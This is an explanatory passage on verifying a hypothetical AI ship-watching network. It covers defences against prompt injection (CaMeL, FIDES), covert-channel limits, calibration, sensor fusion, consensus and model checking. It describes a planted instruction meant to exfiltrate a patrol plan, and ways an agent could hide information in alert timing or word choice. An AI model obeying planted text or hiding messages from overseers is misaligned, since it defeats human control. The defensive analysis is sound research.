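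Information-flow control labels each piece of data, carries the label over to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before the agent acts. Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea in their 2025 framework, CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes the framework's parts. Suppose the analyst asks the ship-watching network to compare a ship's port document with its track and message her if the dates don't match.

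1. A privileged language model reads her request but not the document. It writes a short program that fetches the document, extracts the arrival date, compares it with the track, and messages her if they differ.
2. A quarantined language model reads the document and returns the date. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with its sources and with the people or programs allowed to read it.
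4. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, the values the program wants to pass to it and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose a smuggler has added a sentence to the document telling the network to send the coastguard's patrol plan to an outside address. The privileged model never reads that sentence. The quarantined model may follow it, but can't send anything. If the address still ended up as the recipient of a message, its tag would show that it came from the document, and a suitable policy would deny the call.

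The smuggler can still write a false date that matches the track, in which case the analyst gets no message. The smuggler can't add a step to the program but can influence which of its steps run. Labels control where information goes and what it may be used for, but they don't ensure that it is true.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which lets an agent use untrusted text without its planner (the part that chooses the next action) reading it. If the planner reads such text, everything it decides afterwards is suspect, and a strict policy would block most of its actions. FIDES therefore stores the text under a variable name in the planner's memory, and the planner can work with the name instead. FIDES does this only when the new data is less trusted than what the planner has already read.

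Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as making reservations, sending messages and paying bills while attackers try to redirect them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and performed comparably on the tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that FIDES widened the range of tasks that an agent could complete securely.

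These results depend on the labels. AgentDojo has none, so the FIDES researchers had to infer which data were confidential and make assumptions about which to trust. The network's engineers would face similar choices. A transponder report may come from a reputable data company, but the ship's crew chose the name in it. If the engineers label the whole report as trusted, a smuggler can put instructions in the name and the policy won't block them.

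Labels also can't be used to compare runs, because the interpreter tracks only the current one. It therefore has to refuse any call that might carry restricted information, including some harmless ones. It would catch the leak to the weather service only if it labeled the choice of channel as depending on secret findings, rather than labeling only data copied directly from them.

Two recent papers extend CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, so that engineers can check a plan before it runs and can require that something eventually happen. Such a requirement matters for an alerting agent, because an agent that never sends an alert would satisfy any policy that only forbids things. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers systems of several agents, where an injection can arrive in a message from another agent. It predicts that systems will lose less usefulness to CaMeL as language models get better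 at planning and writing code.

### The output that has to remain

Even a perfectly confined network must be able to communicate with the analyst to be useful. Lampson described the same kind of channel in the bill a program issues for its use. He estimated that restricting the bill's format could reduce a leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and suggested limiting a channel's capacity where closing it would cost too much.

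If the receiver of an alert can distinguish N different signals, each carries at most log₂ N bits. Suppose the network must show one of three levels ("nothing", "watch" or "urgent") every hour. It can then send at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits an hour, though other formats allow much more.

| What the network may send each hour | Possible signals | Maximum bits per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One of three levels, exactly on the hour | 3 | 1.6 |
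| One of three levels, in any minute of the hour | 180 | 7.5 |
| One of three levels and a pointer to one of 1,000 records, on the hour | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 characters of lower-case letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰⁰ | 4,755 |

The network in the second row sends only three alert levels, but the minute in which it sends one can carry more information than the level itself. To prevent this, a separate, trusted program should hold each alert and release it on the hour. Lampson proposed a similar measure for covert channels, in which the operating system slows a program down if necessary so that its timing matches what the customer specified.

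The last row is an upper limit, since most sequences of letters are nonsense. But sensible text can still hide a lot of information. If a message has twenty places where either of two wordings would sound natural, the choice of wordings can carry 20 bits without the analyst noticing anything odd.

At 1.6 bits an hour, copying a one-megabyte file would take more than 500 years, while a ten-digit telephone number would take about 21 hours. A narrow channel therefore protects large collections of data well but small secrets badly. It also leaves no room for a long, persuasive argument. It doesn't limit the harm a single signal can do, because one false "urgent" is enough to launch a patrol boat.

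If the agent could send only one of three levels, the analyst would also lack the source data she needs to check an alert. The third row of the table is a compromise. The agent sends a level and the number of one stored record, and a trusted display program fetches that record from an archive the agent can't change. This adds about 10 bits an hour, far less than free text would. The agent could still mislead her by picking an unrepresentative record, so the display should also let her open the records before and after it.

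## What should be verified when the only output is information?

Even if engineers confine the ship-watching network to one narrow channel, it can still send wrong, late or misleading alerts. Engineers can set a robot a requirement such as "never touch a person" and check it with a camera. The network never touches anybody, so its engineers have to write requirements for the information itself. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) lists other software-only systems in the same position, including programs that help with criminal sentencing, shortlist job applicants, mark students' work or recommend investments.

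Leahy and colleagues point out that most autonomous systems need their own simplified picture of their surroundings, and that it isn't clear how to verify that such a picture is correct. Engineers can partly avoid this problem with a robot by checking how it moves, but they can't do this with the network because the picture is its only output.

Five properties cover much of what the analyst needs.

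| Property | Example of a requirement | What is needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 95% of reported positions are within 5 km of the ship | The ships' true positions |
| Calibration | About 70% of the alerts that state a 70% chance turn out to be right | The truth about many alerts |
| Timeliness | The analyst gets an alert within ten minutes of the network having the data for it | The trace, with reliable clocks |
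| Traceable sources | Every statement in an alert points to stored records that support it | The trace and the archive |
| No double counting | A report that arrives by several routes counts only once | The origin of every report |

A single accuracy figure isn't enough when the output is a yes or a no. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ships are hiding, and the network sends 30 alerts, of which 15 are right. It has classified 98% of the ships correctly, but a network that never sent an alert would score the same. The specification should therefore set separate minimums for the share of hiding ships that the network finds, which is 75% in this example, and the share of its alerts that are right, which is 50%. The trace doesn't show which ships are really hiding, so engineers need known cases from elsewhere, such as a coastguard vessel sent out with its transponder off.

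Timeliness depends partly on external data feeds. The specification given earlier allows an hour from a satellite detection to an alert, but the network has to consider transponder reports from up to thirty minutes after the detection. If those reports take twenty minutes to arrive, the network has ten minutes left to issue an alert. If they take forty, it can't meet the specification however fast it is. The engineers should therefore require the network to finish within ten minutes and record, as an environment assumption, that the feeds deliver reports within twenty. Each position also needs a timestamp, because a ship at 12 knots covers about 22 kilometres in an hour.

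A program can check that every statement in an alert points to a record that was in the archive before the alert went out. Checking that the record supports the statement is easy for "the ship was here at 14:10" and hard for "the ship was behaving suspiciously". The pointers should lead to the original reports, because if they stop at another node's summary, the analyst can't tell whether two citations come from the same report.

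### Calibration

Suppose each alert states a probability that the ship is hiding. Let Y be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and let p̂ be the stated probability. The network is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p for every p that it states.

A network seldom states exactly the same probability often enough to test this, so engineers usually group the alerts into bins and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

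ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |o_b − f_b|

Here N is the number of alerts, n_b is the number in bin b, f_b is the average stated probability of those alerts, and o_b is the share of them that were right. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented alerts.

| Stated probability | Alerts | Average stated | Ships really hiding | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 300 | 10% | 36 (12%) | 2 points | 0.006 |
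| 20–40% | 250 | 30% | 75 (30%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 40–60% | 200 | 50% | 90 (45%) | 5 points | 0.010 |
| 60–80% | 150 | 70% | 90 (60%) | 10 points | 0.015 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 90% | 70 (70%) | 20 points | 0.020 |

The ECE is low, at 0.051 or about five percentage points, but the largest gap is in the top bin, where the coastguard is most likely to launch a boat. A specification should limit the gap in that bin as well as the average, and set a minimum number of alerts. With only ten alerts in the top bin, a perfectly calibrated network would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

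Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In this example 36.1% of the ships were hiding, so a network that output 36.1% for every ship would have an ECE of zero but be useless. The average squared error (lower is better) shows the problem, because it is 0.231 for that network and about 0.197 for the one in the table, even though the one in the table is worse calibrated.

The coastguard will also tend to inspect ships with high scores, which leaves little evidence about low-scoring ones. Inspecting a few low-scoring ships at random would help, but it costs money and most of those inspections would find nothing.

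### One report counted twice

Suppose a transponder report gives a ship's position along the coast with an error variance of 4 square kilometres, which means a typical error of 2 kilometres. Two nodes receive the same report, and each sends the fusion node the same estimate x, with a variance of 4.

If the two estimates had independent errors, the fusion node could add their *information*, which is one divided by the variance:

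1/P = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P = 2.

The fused position is the average of x and x, which is x. Its true error variance is therefore still 4, but the network now reports a variance of 2. An interval that should miss the ship 5% of the time misses it about 17% of the time.

Each node gave a correct variance for its own estimate, so neither made a mistake. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with robot swarms, where engineers can specify each robot in the usual way, but the behaviour that matters is that of the whole swarm.

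The error can grow if nodes exchange estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) considers two parties that take turns sending each other their estimates and fuse them as if they were independent. With the numbers above, and a ship that stays put, the stated variance falls to 2 after one message, 1.33 after two and 0.028 after ten. The stated typical error would then be about 170 metres, even though all the information came from one report with a typical error of 2 kilometres.

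A network this confident gives new evidence too little weight. A satellite detection with a variance of 1 should get 80% of the weight, but after those ten messages it gets less than 3%. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, show the effect in a simulation where a car and a truck track a van and exchange estimates. When the van turns left at a junction, the estimate that doesn't account for the information the vehicles already share carries on past the turn. This is only one simulated example, though Forsling and colleagues call it typical.

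The same mistake affects probabilities. Suppose a ship has a 10% chance of hiding, and a tip-off arrives that is nine times as likely if the ship is hiding as if it isn't. The chance rises to 50%. If two nodes pass on the same tip-off and the network treats their reports as separate evidence, the chance rises to 90%.

Engineers can look for overconfidence by dividing each squared error by the stated variance. The average, known as NEES, should be close to 1 for a position along a line, and here it would be 2. Calculating NEES requires the true positions. A related statistic, NIS, uses the difference between the predicted position and the next measurement, both of which the network already has. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends monitoring both statistics and treating lasting deviations as a sign that someone has overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise.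 NIS won't help if the next measurement is another copy of the old report, because the copy will agree closely with the prediction.

### Covariance intersection

The simplest fix is to number each report when it enters the network and discard the copies. This works only if the numbers stay with the data. They can be lost when a node passes on its conclusion without its sources, or when an outside company merges the data before selling them.

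Forsling and colleagues list two causes of correlated errors besides shared reports. Sensors can interfere with each other, and separate trackers can share an error about how the target moves. If two nodes assume that a ship will hold its course and it turns, both will be wrong in the same direction. After several updates, these errors mix with the shared information, and the fusion node can no longer separate the two.

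In 1997 Julier and Uhlmann proposed *covariance intersection*, a method for fusing estimates whose correlation is unknown. The derivation is simplest for a position along a line, with two estimates x̂₁ and x̂₂ whose error variances are P₁ and P₂.

1. Give the estimates weights k and 1 − k. The variance of the fused error is V = k²P₁ + (1 − k)²P₂ + 2k(1 − k)c, where c is the unknown covariance between the two errors. It can't exceed √(P₁P₂).
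2. Choose any number ω between 0 and 1. Since 2ab ≤ ta² + b²/t for any positive t, setting t = (1 − ω)/ω gives an upper limit that doesn't contain c: V ≤ k²P₁/ω + (1 − k)²P₂/(1 − ω).
3. Choose the k that makes this limit as small as possible. The limit then becomes the stated variance P_CI, where 1/P_CI = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂.

The fused estimate is x̂_CI = P_CI × (ωx̂₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x̂₂/P₂). For the two copies of the transponder report, 1/P_CI = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4. The stated variance is therefore 4 for every ω, which is correct.

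For positions on a map, the variances become covariance matrices and the same formula holds with matrix inverses. Engineers usually choose the ω that minimises the trace or the determinant of the result, two measures of its overall uncertainty. The guarantee is then

P_CI ⪰ E[(x̂_CI − x)(x̂_CI − x)ᵀ],

where x is the true position and ⪰ means that the stated uncertainty is at least as large as the real uncertainty in every direction. This holds for any correlation, as long as neither input understates its own uncertainty. Many engineers call the property *consistency*, but Forsling and colleagues prefer *conservativeness*. Their word is less likely to mislead, because a consistent estimate can still be a long way from the ship.

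This approach loses precision when the inputs are independent. This table compares three ways of fusing two estimates, each with a variance of 4, using equal weights.

| Method | Stated variance, same report | True variance, same report | Stated variance, independent reports | True variance, independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance intersection | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
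| Compare report numbers | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Along a line, covariance intersection never gives more certainty than the better report alone, even when the reports are independent, because the best choice of ω selects the estimate with the smaller variance. It does better on a map when the sources are weak in different directions. Suppose one source has a variance of 1 north–south and 9 east–west, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, which is twice the 0.9 that independence would justify but far better overall than either source alone.

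A more sophisticated formula won't recover much of the loss. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, prove that covariance intersection is optimal among linear rules that are unbiased and stay conservative under every possible correlation. Earlier work had proved this for two complete estimates. Their result also covers partial ones, such as a satellite detection that gives a ship's position but not its course. Doing better requires some information about how the network's sources depend on each other, so traceable sources improve precision as well as letting the analyst check an alert.

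### Nodes that fail or lie

The guarantee fails if a node understates its uncertainty. A faulty node that reports a variance of 0.01 gets all the weight over one that correctly reports 4. The proof by Trumpf and colleagues also assumes unbiased estimates, and a smuggler who broadcasts a false position violates that assumption.

Suppose the coastguard has several stations, each with its own fusion node, and all of them must give the same answer about a ship. A node with a *Byzantine* fault can do anything, including sending "hiding" to one station and "not hiding" to another. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) defines Byzantine agreement as a problem in which each node starts with a preferred value and all the non-faulty nodes must settle on one of those values. If up to f nodes may have Byzantine faults,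 a deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement only with at least 3f + 1 nodes.

So tolerating one faulty node requires four nodes in total. With only three, node A might receive "hiding" from node B while node C reports that B sent "not hiding". A can't tell whether C misreported the message or B sent two different ones. A fourth node, D, can also pass on what it received from B. If only one of the four is faulty, the non-faulty nodes can take the majority of these versions and reach the same answer.

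The bound depends on nodes being able to identify the sender of a message, and on messages between honest nodes arriving within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision even when only one node might crash. If nodes can sign messages so that nobody can forge them, fewer nodes are enough. The bound also depends on at most f nodes being faulty, but copies of the same program may all fail together.

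Nodes can agree on something false, however many of them there are. If the ship's captain transmits a false position by transponder and all four nodes read that report, they can follow the protocol perfectly and still agree on the false position. The definition requires the agreed value to be one that a node started with, but it doesn't require that value to be correct.

Protecting the network from false data therefore takes more sources that observe the same fact, not more nodes. If at most f sources report false data and all the others are right, a total of 2f + 1 is enough for a majority vote. But the ship-watching network has only two sources for a ship's position at sea, the satellites and the transponder. When they disagree, the network can detect an error but can't identify which source is right, so the alert should show both positions.

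### What each program knows

Some requirements concern whether a program has enough information to make a claim. Suppose an alert may be labeled "confirmed" only if two separate reports support it. The alerting agent must be able to determine that the reports are separate, not just happen to receive two that are.

*Epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge, can express this. The formula K_i φ means that agent i knows φ. It is true in a given state if φ holds in every reachable state where agent i has the same data. The requirement is then

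AG (confirmed → K_a separate),

where AG means "in every state the system can reach", a is the alerting agent, and "separate" means that the two supporting reports have different origins.

Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe a model checker that can test such formulas. Engineers describe each program as an agent, with its possible data, its possible actions, the actions it may take in each situation, and how its data change. To find where the agent knows that the reports are separate, MCMAS does the following:

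1. It finds all reachable states in which the reports are not separate.
2. It adds every reachable state that the agent can't distinguish from one of those.
3. It removes all of these from the set of reachable states. In the states that remain, the agent knows.

If the system can reach a "confirmed" label from some initial state without this knowledge, the specification fails, and MCMAS can produce a counterexample. Suppose the agent sees only which nodes sent a warning.

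| State | Real origins | What the agent sees | What it would see with report numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both nodes used report 17 | Warnings from nodes 1 and 2 | 17 and 17 |
| 2 | The nodes used reports 17 and 18 | Warnings from nodes 1 and 2 | 17 and 18 |

The reports are separate in state 2, but the agent doesn't know it, because state 1 looks the same. Labelling the alert "confirmed" in either state violates the specification. If the nodes also send report numbers, the agent can tell the states apart, and a rule that confirms only when the numbers differ meets the specification. This assumes that each original report has only one number.

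The same logic can express secrecy requirements. The network that requested a southern weather forecast only when it had flagged a ship in the south would violate AG ¬K_w flagged, which requires that the weather service, w, never know that a ship has been flagged. MCMAS can also check *distributed knowledge*, which is what a group of agents would know if they pooled their data. A useful requirement for an intelligence network would be that whenever its nodes could together work out that a ship is hiding, the alerting agent eventually knows it too.

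These checks are limited by the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lomuscio and colleagues write that model-checking techniques can handle 10²⁵ states and more, but 84 yes-or-no variables are enough to produce that many, so engineers would normally model a few ships and nodes rather than the whole sea. An agent in MCMAS also retains past data only if the engineers include them in its current state. The model of a weather service that keeps a log may therefore omit information the service has.

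Small models can still be informative. Alpturer and colleagues used another model checker, MCK, on published agreement protocols and found several in which nodes waited longer to decide than they needed to, given the information they had. Their models covered nodes that crash or fail to send messages, but not nodes that send false information.

The word "knows" can mislead when the agent is a person. In the model, an analyst with 400 alerts on her screen knows everything they contain and everything that follows from them. A proof that K_analyst φ holds shows that the display gave her enough information to infer φ, but an experiment is needed to test whether she noticed that information.

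### Relevance and fair summary

An alert can have all five properties and still mislead. Suppose the network sends this alert: "The ship's transponder was silent for six hours on 3 March, near a known smuggling route." The statement is accurate, prompt and traceable to a record that is counted only once, and the stated probability comes from a well-calibrated system. But the alert omits that there was a storm that night and that six other ships nearby also lost their signals, which the analyst would surely want to know.

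A precise test of fairness could require an alert to mention every record that would change the stated probability by more than ten points. This would catch the omission of the storm if the network's calculation accounted for how storms affect transponders. Otherwise, the network would calculate no change and the alert would pass. An alert could also pass if it omitted ten records that each shift the probability by three points, although together they might reverse the conclusion.

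Relevance is even harder to verify, because it depends on what the analyst already knows and what she has to decide. Engineers could measure how often she opens an alert, but a network trained to maximise that rate may learn to write alarming alerts.

Leahy and colleagues note that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to write down as requirements. They suspect that existing specification languages can't express some of the properties people care about. Abeywickrama and colleagues find the same problem in medicine, where much of what experts know is unwritten, so it is hard to list everything a diagnostic program should do. They deliberately left formal statements for later, when people better understand what such specifications need to contain.

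Parts of these vague requirements can still be made precise. Abeywickrama and colleagues want diagnostic specifications to require that results don't vary with the instrument or its operator, and to cover different conditions and degrees of severity. They also warn about "shortcuts", in which a program scores well by relying on irrelevant details, as happened with programs that detected Covid-19 from X-ray images. The ship-watching network might learn to rate ships from one country as suspicious because the coastguard used to inspect them most. Its engineers could require that changing only the flag in a record doesn't affect the score. They would first have to decide that flags are irrelevant, and an analyst who has seen smugglers change flags may disagree.

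People have to judge samples of whatever remains. Two experienced analysts could read the source records for fifty alerts, without seeing the alerts, and write down what a colleague would need to know. The engineers could then count how many of those points are missing from each alert. Where the analysts' lists differ a lot, the requirement isn't yet clear enough to verify.

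## Can a system's decisions be verified separately from their effects?

Many requirements on an alert depend on facts that the ship-watching network can't observe, such as where a ship really was. Roboticists have a similar problem, because they can't predict everything a robot will meet. One solution is to verify only the robot's decisions and analyse their effects by other means. This looks like the robotics method most ready to transfer, since the part it verifies is already software.

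### An agent above the controllers

The method needs a system in which a separate part makes the important decisions. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a common design with three layers. The bottom layer is hardware, such as sensors and engines. The middle layer contains controllers, such as an autopilot that keeps an aircraft on course. The top layer is an agent that makes the important decisions, such as where to fly instead if something breaks.

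Controllers work with continuous quantities and the agent works with plain facts, so something has to translate between them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate program for this. For example, the program can turn a drop in fuel pressure into the statement that a thruster is broken.

Fisher and colleagues write that some applications that are purely software have a similar structure. In the ship-watching network, the fusion node would do the translating. It calculates with positions and probabilities, then sends the alerting agent a message that a sighting is "corroborated", meaning that two reports with separate origins support it.

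The agent at the top must be a *rational agent*, a program with explicit reasons for its choices. Most designs give it beliefs, desires and intentions. These words have technical meanings here. A belief is a statement that the program has stored, which may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the program is pursuing now. The programmer also writes plans, each of which has three parts:

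- The *trigger* is an event, such as a new goal to report a sighting.
- The *guard* is a condition on the agent's beliefs, such as "the sighting is corroborated".
- The *body* lists what to do, such as "send the alert, then store the belief that the analyst knows".

The agent can use a plan only when its beliefs satisfy the plan's guard, so an engineer can find out why it sent an alert by looking at the beliefs it had stored.

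Fisher and colleagues verify such a system in four steps:

1. Model the agent's behaviour and describe its interface, which means everything it can receive and send.
2. Model check the agent in an unrestricted environment, where any of those inputs can arrive in any combination. This establishes some property of the agent.
3. Add what is known about the environment, written as logical statements, and derive properties of the larger system.
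4. If the agent changes, go back to step 1. If only the knowledge of the environment changes, redo step 3.

The last step could save the network's engineers a lot of work. If they switched satellite companies, they would have to revise their assumptions about the feed, but they could keep the proof about the agent as long as the new feed didn't lead to new kinds of message.

### Checking choices against beliefs

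An ordinary safety requirement has the form □¬bad, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". Proving it for a robot requires a model of the robot's surroundings. Dennis and colleagues replace this requirement with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". A model checker can test this by reading the agent's stored beliefs, without a model of the world.

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is slightly weaker than the formula itself because an agent with no belief either way satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula. For example, the rule "Never alert on a sighting that you believe is uncorroborated" permits an alert about a sighting nobody has looked into, while "Alert only on a sighting that you believe is corroborated" forbids it. Dennis and colleagues use the stricter form when they check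 particular actions in their case studies.

Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for judging an agent by its beliefs. The practical reason is that no model of the world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will cause. The other is that we judge people this way. We consider someone's behaviour safe if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but engineers can check this for a rational agent. They can also distinguish an agent that caused danger by mistake from one that chose an option it believed to be dangerous.

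But an agent could pass such a check through ignorance, for example by never looking for evidence against its beliefs. Fisher and colleagues therefore leave the accuracy of the beliefs to a second, separate analysis. For an aircraft, much of that analysis concerns sensors. An advisory system's alert is little more than a belief passed on to the analyst, so the second analysis covers most of what can go wrong. Verifying decisions alone therefore removes a smaller share of the risk from the ship-watching network than from an aircraft.

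The method covers more of the risk in a system that acts digitally, where some important requirements are about permission. Fisher and colleagues verified aviation rules, including one that an unmanned aircraft believes it is taxiing only if it believes it has clearance to taxi. A network that could block ships from a port might similarly be required to place a hold only if it believes the analyst has authorised the hold.

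### Robots, satellites and cars

In the simplest case study by Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for someone buried in rubble. They verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. At each step, the model checker explored both the case where the robot saw someone and the case where it didn't.

Proving that the robot actually finds the person required three additional assumptions: the sensors are right, the motors work, and the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

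Their second case study used code from an existing project on satellites that fly in formation. The developers had already tested the code in simulation and on physical equipment. The table gives some of the results, obtained on a dual-core laptop. All of these results depend on assumptions about the environment, such as that a satellite receives a plan when it asks for one, except the two rows about a follower's reports and the leader's assignments.

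| What the model checker verified | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite whose thrusters never fail eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| A satellite with three thrusters that can fail eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A satellite with one thruster that can fail, but that it can always fix, eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
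| A follower reports that it is in position only if it believes it is | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| The leader never believes it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| After a square formation, the leader eventually believes the satellites have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These times are long for so few states. The model checker, AJPF, is slow because it runs the agent's actual program and must carry out the agent's reasoning to produce each new state. This avoids building a separate model by hand, but Dennis and colleagues call the slowness their most urgent problem. In the third row, they let only one thruster fail because including the others would have taken too long.

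The checks still found faults that testing had missed. In one case, the satellite had no plan for what to do if it received news of another broken thruster after abandoning a manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues describe another case, in which a satellite correcting its path received a request to move elsewhere and tried to go to two places at once. Both faults depend on the order in which information arrives, so they could just as easily occur in a system without a body.

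The third case study, a car with adaptive cruise control, shows how a proof about decisions can be combined with one about physics. Other researchers had already proved that a certain formula gives a safe distance between cars. Dennis and colleagues verified that their agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe, and assumed that another part of the system calculates the distance correctly.

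### An alert that needs corroboration

The satellite that reports its position only if it believes it is there provides a good model for the ship-watching network. The corresponding requirement is that the alerting agent *alerts only if it believes the sighting is corroborated*:

□(alert → B corroborated),

where "alert" is true at the moment the agent sends one.

Suppose the analyst wants to see the ship's port document with every alert. The engineers first write two plans. In the first, the agent fetches the document if it believes that a sighting is corroborated. In the second, it sends the alert when the document arrives.

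The fusion node can withdraw a corroboration, for instance if it discovers that both reports came from the same broadcast. The model checker allows this to happen at any time and finds a run that violates the requirement:

1. The fusion node reports that the sighting is corroborated.
2. The agent fetches the port document.
3. The fusion node withdraws the corroboration.
4. The agent sends the alert anyway.

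A tester would see this only if a withdrawal happened to arrive during a fetch. To fix it, the engineers make the agent check its belief again before it sends the alert, and discard the document if the corroboration has gone. The corrected agent has six states for each sighting:

| State | Stage | Believes the sighting is corroborated? | What the agent does | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
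| 1 | Waiting | No | Waits | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Waiting | Yes | Fetches the document | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Document ready | No | Discards the document | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Document ready | Yes | Sends the alert | 5, 6 |
| 5 | Alert sent | No | Nothing | 5, 6 |
| 6 | Alert sent | Yes | Nothing | 5, 6 |

The agent can reach all six states, but it sends an alert only in state 4, where it believes the sighting is corroborated, so the check passes. In state 5, the fusion node has withdrawn the corroboration after the alert went out. This doesn't violate the requirement, although the engineers might add another requiring the agent to send the analyst a correction.

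An agent that never alerted would pass too, so the engineers also require the agent to eventually alert if it believes, and continues to believe, that a sighting is corroborated. The agent in the table meets this requirement by going from state 2 to state 4, but only because the table assumes that the port registry always supplies the document. Without that assumption, the engineers can prove only that the agent either alerts or is still waiting for the registry.

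Suppose a faulty transponder report places an innocent ship in a closed area. The network buys the same report from two companies under different numbers, so the fusion node wrongly marks the sighting as corroborated. The agent passes through states 1, 2 and 4 and sends an alert, and the coastguard launches a boat unnecessarily. The agent has still met its requirement, because it believed the sighting was corroborated.

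An environment assumption closes the gap:

□(B corroborated → corroborated).

This assumption means that whenever the agent believes a sighting is corroborated, two reports with separate origins support it. Together with the model-checking result, it implies □(alert → corroborated), so the agent never alerts on an uncorroborated sighting. Reselling one report under two numbers makes the assumption false, so the engineers now know they have to prevent or detect such reselling. To show that the agent doesn't miss corroborated sightings, they would also need the reverse assumption, that the agent learns of every corroboration.

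The assumption is false whenever a withdrawal is on its way to the agent. If messages from the fusion node take up to a minute to arrive, the engineers can conclude only that each sighting was corroborated at some point in the minute before the alert. Even a corroborated sighting may be wrong, since two separate sources can both make mistakes.

### Data sources in place of physics

A proof that a satellite reaches its position needs results about physical control, for example that firing the thrusters according to a plan moves the satellite to the planned position. The ship-watching network's actions are messages to other programs, so a proof about it needs assumptions about data and communication instead.

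| Assumption for a satellite | Counterpart for the ship-watching network |
|---|---|
| When the agent asks for a plan, it gets one | When the agent asks for a port document, it gets one |
| Carrying out the plan takes the satellite to its position | Sending an alert puts it on the analyst's screen |
| If the agent believes it is in position, it is | If the agent believes a sighting is corroborated, it is |

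The network's assumptions are probably harder to rely on than the satellite's. Engineers can test a satellite's thruster, and the laws of motion won't change afterwards, but a data company can change its software overnight, and a smuggler has a reason to make the network's assumptions false. The network's advantage is that its inputs are already data and easy to store. Its engineers can therefore check how often the port registry failed to answer, although they can't always tell when two reports had the same origin.

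The leader agent in the satellite study resembled a system with no physical body. It assigned positions to the other satellites, but it controlled no hardware directly and received all its information as messages. Dennis and colleagues read the code of the agents that sent these messages to work out which ones could arrive. They point out that their results don't cover unknown agents, corrupted messages or malicious agents that send conflicting messages.

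The network's engineers can't read the code of everyone who supplies data, so the model checker would have to try every message that the agent might accept. Twenty independent yes-or-no inputs give 1,048,576 combinations at each step, far too many for a tool that took over an hour to explore 16,609 states. The engineers could have the fusion node reduce the 20 inputs to one or two, which would make the agent easy to check. But then the fusion node would make most of the judgements, and more of the risk would lie in beliefs whose accuracy the check doesn't test.

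### A software fault on a spacecraft

NASA's Deep Space 1 provides evidence that model checking can find faults in decision-making software that tests miss. The spacecraft launched in October 1998 with the Remote Agent, an experimental AI control system. Before the flight, researchers used the model checker SPIN to check the part of the Remote Agent that carries out plans. They first translated a simplified version of the program into SPIN's language by hand. Pecheur reports in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* that the modelling took a month and a half and the checking took less than a week.

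SPIN found five concurrency errors, which are faults in how programs interact when they run at the same time. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the developers acknowledged testing wouldn't have found the errors.

A hypothetical fault in the ship-watching network shows how such errors arise. The alerting agent checks for new messages, finds none and prepares to sleep until the fusion node wakes it. Just before the agent falls asleep, the fusion node delivers a message and sends the wake-up signal, which has no effect because the agent is still awake. The agent then goes to sleep. If the fusion node is waiting for a reply before it sends anything else, both programs wait forever, which is called a *deadlock*. The usual remedy is a *critical section*, a stretch of code that one program must finish before another can interfere.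 Here, checking for messages and going to sleep should be in one critical section.

On 18 May 1999, a deadlock in the Remote Agent forced NASA to suspend the experiment. *Model Checking Programs* (Visser, Havelund and colleagues) explains that programmers had left out a critical section. SPIN had revealed the same mistake before the flight, but somebody later repeated it in a related module. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) reports that testing missed the error, which appeared 96 million kilometres from Earth. The trade journalist McHale quotes Muscettola, of the experiment's team, as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. The team later resumed the experiment and, according to NASA officials, met all its objectives.

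After the failure, researchers spent a weekend investigating whether verification could have found the fault. They seem to have concluded that it could have, since Havelund, Lowry and colleagues say their paper shows that formal tools can find concurrency errors that cause a spacecraft to lose functions.

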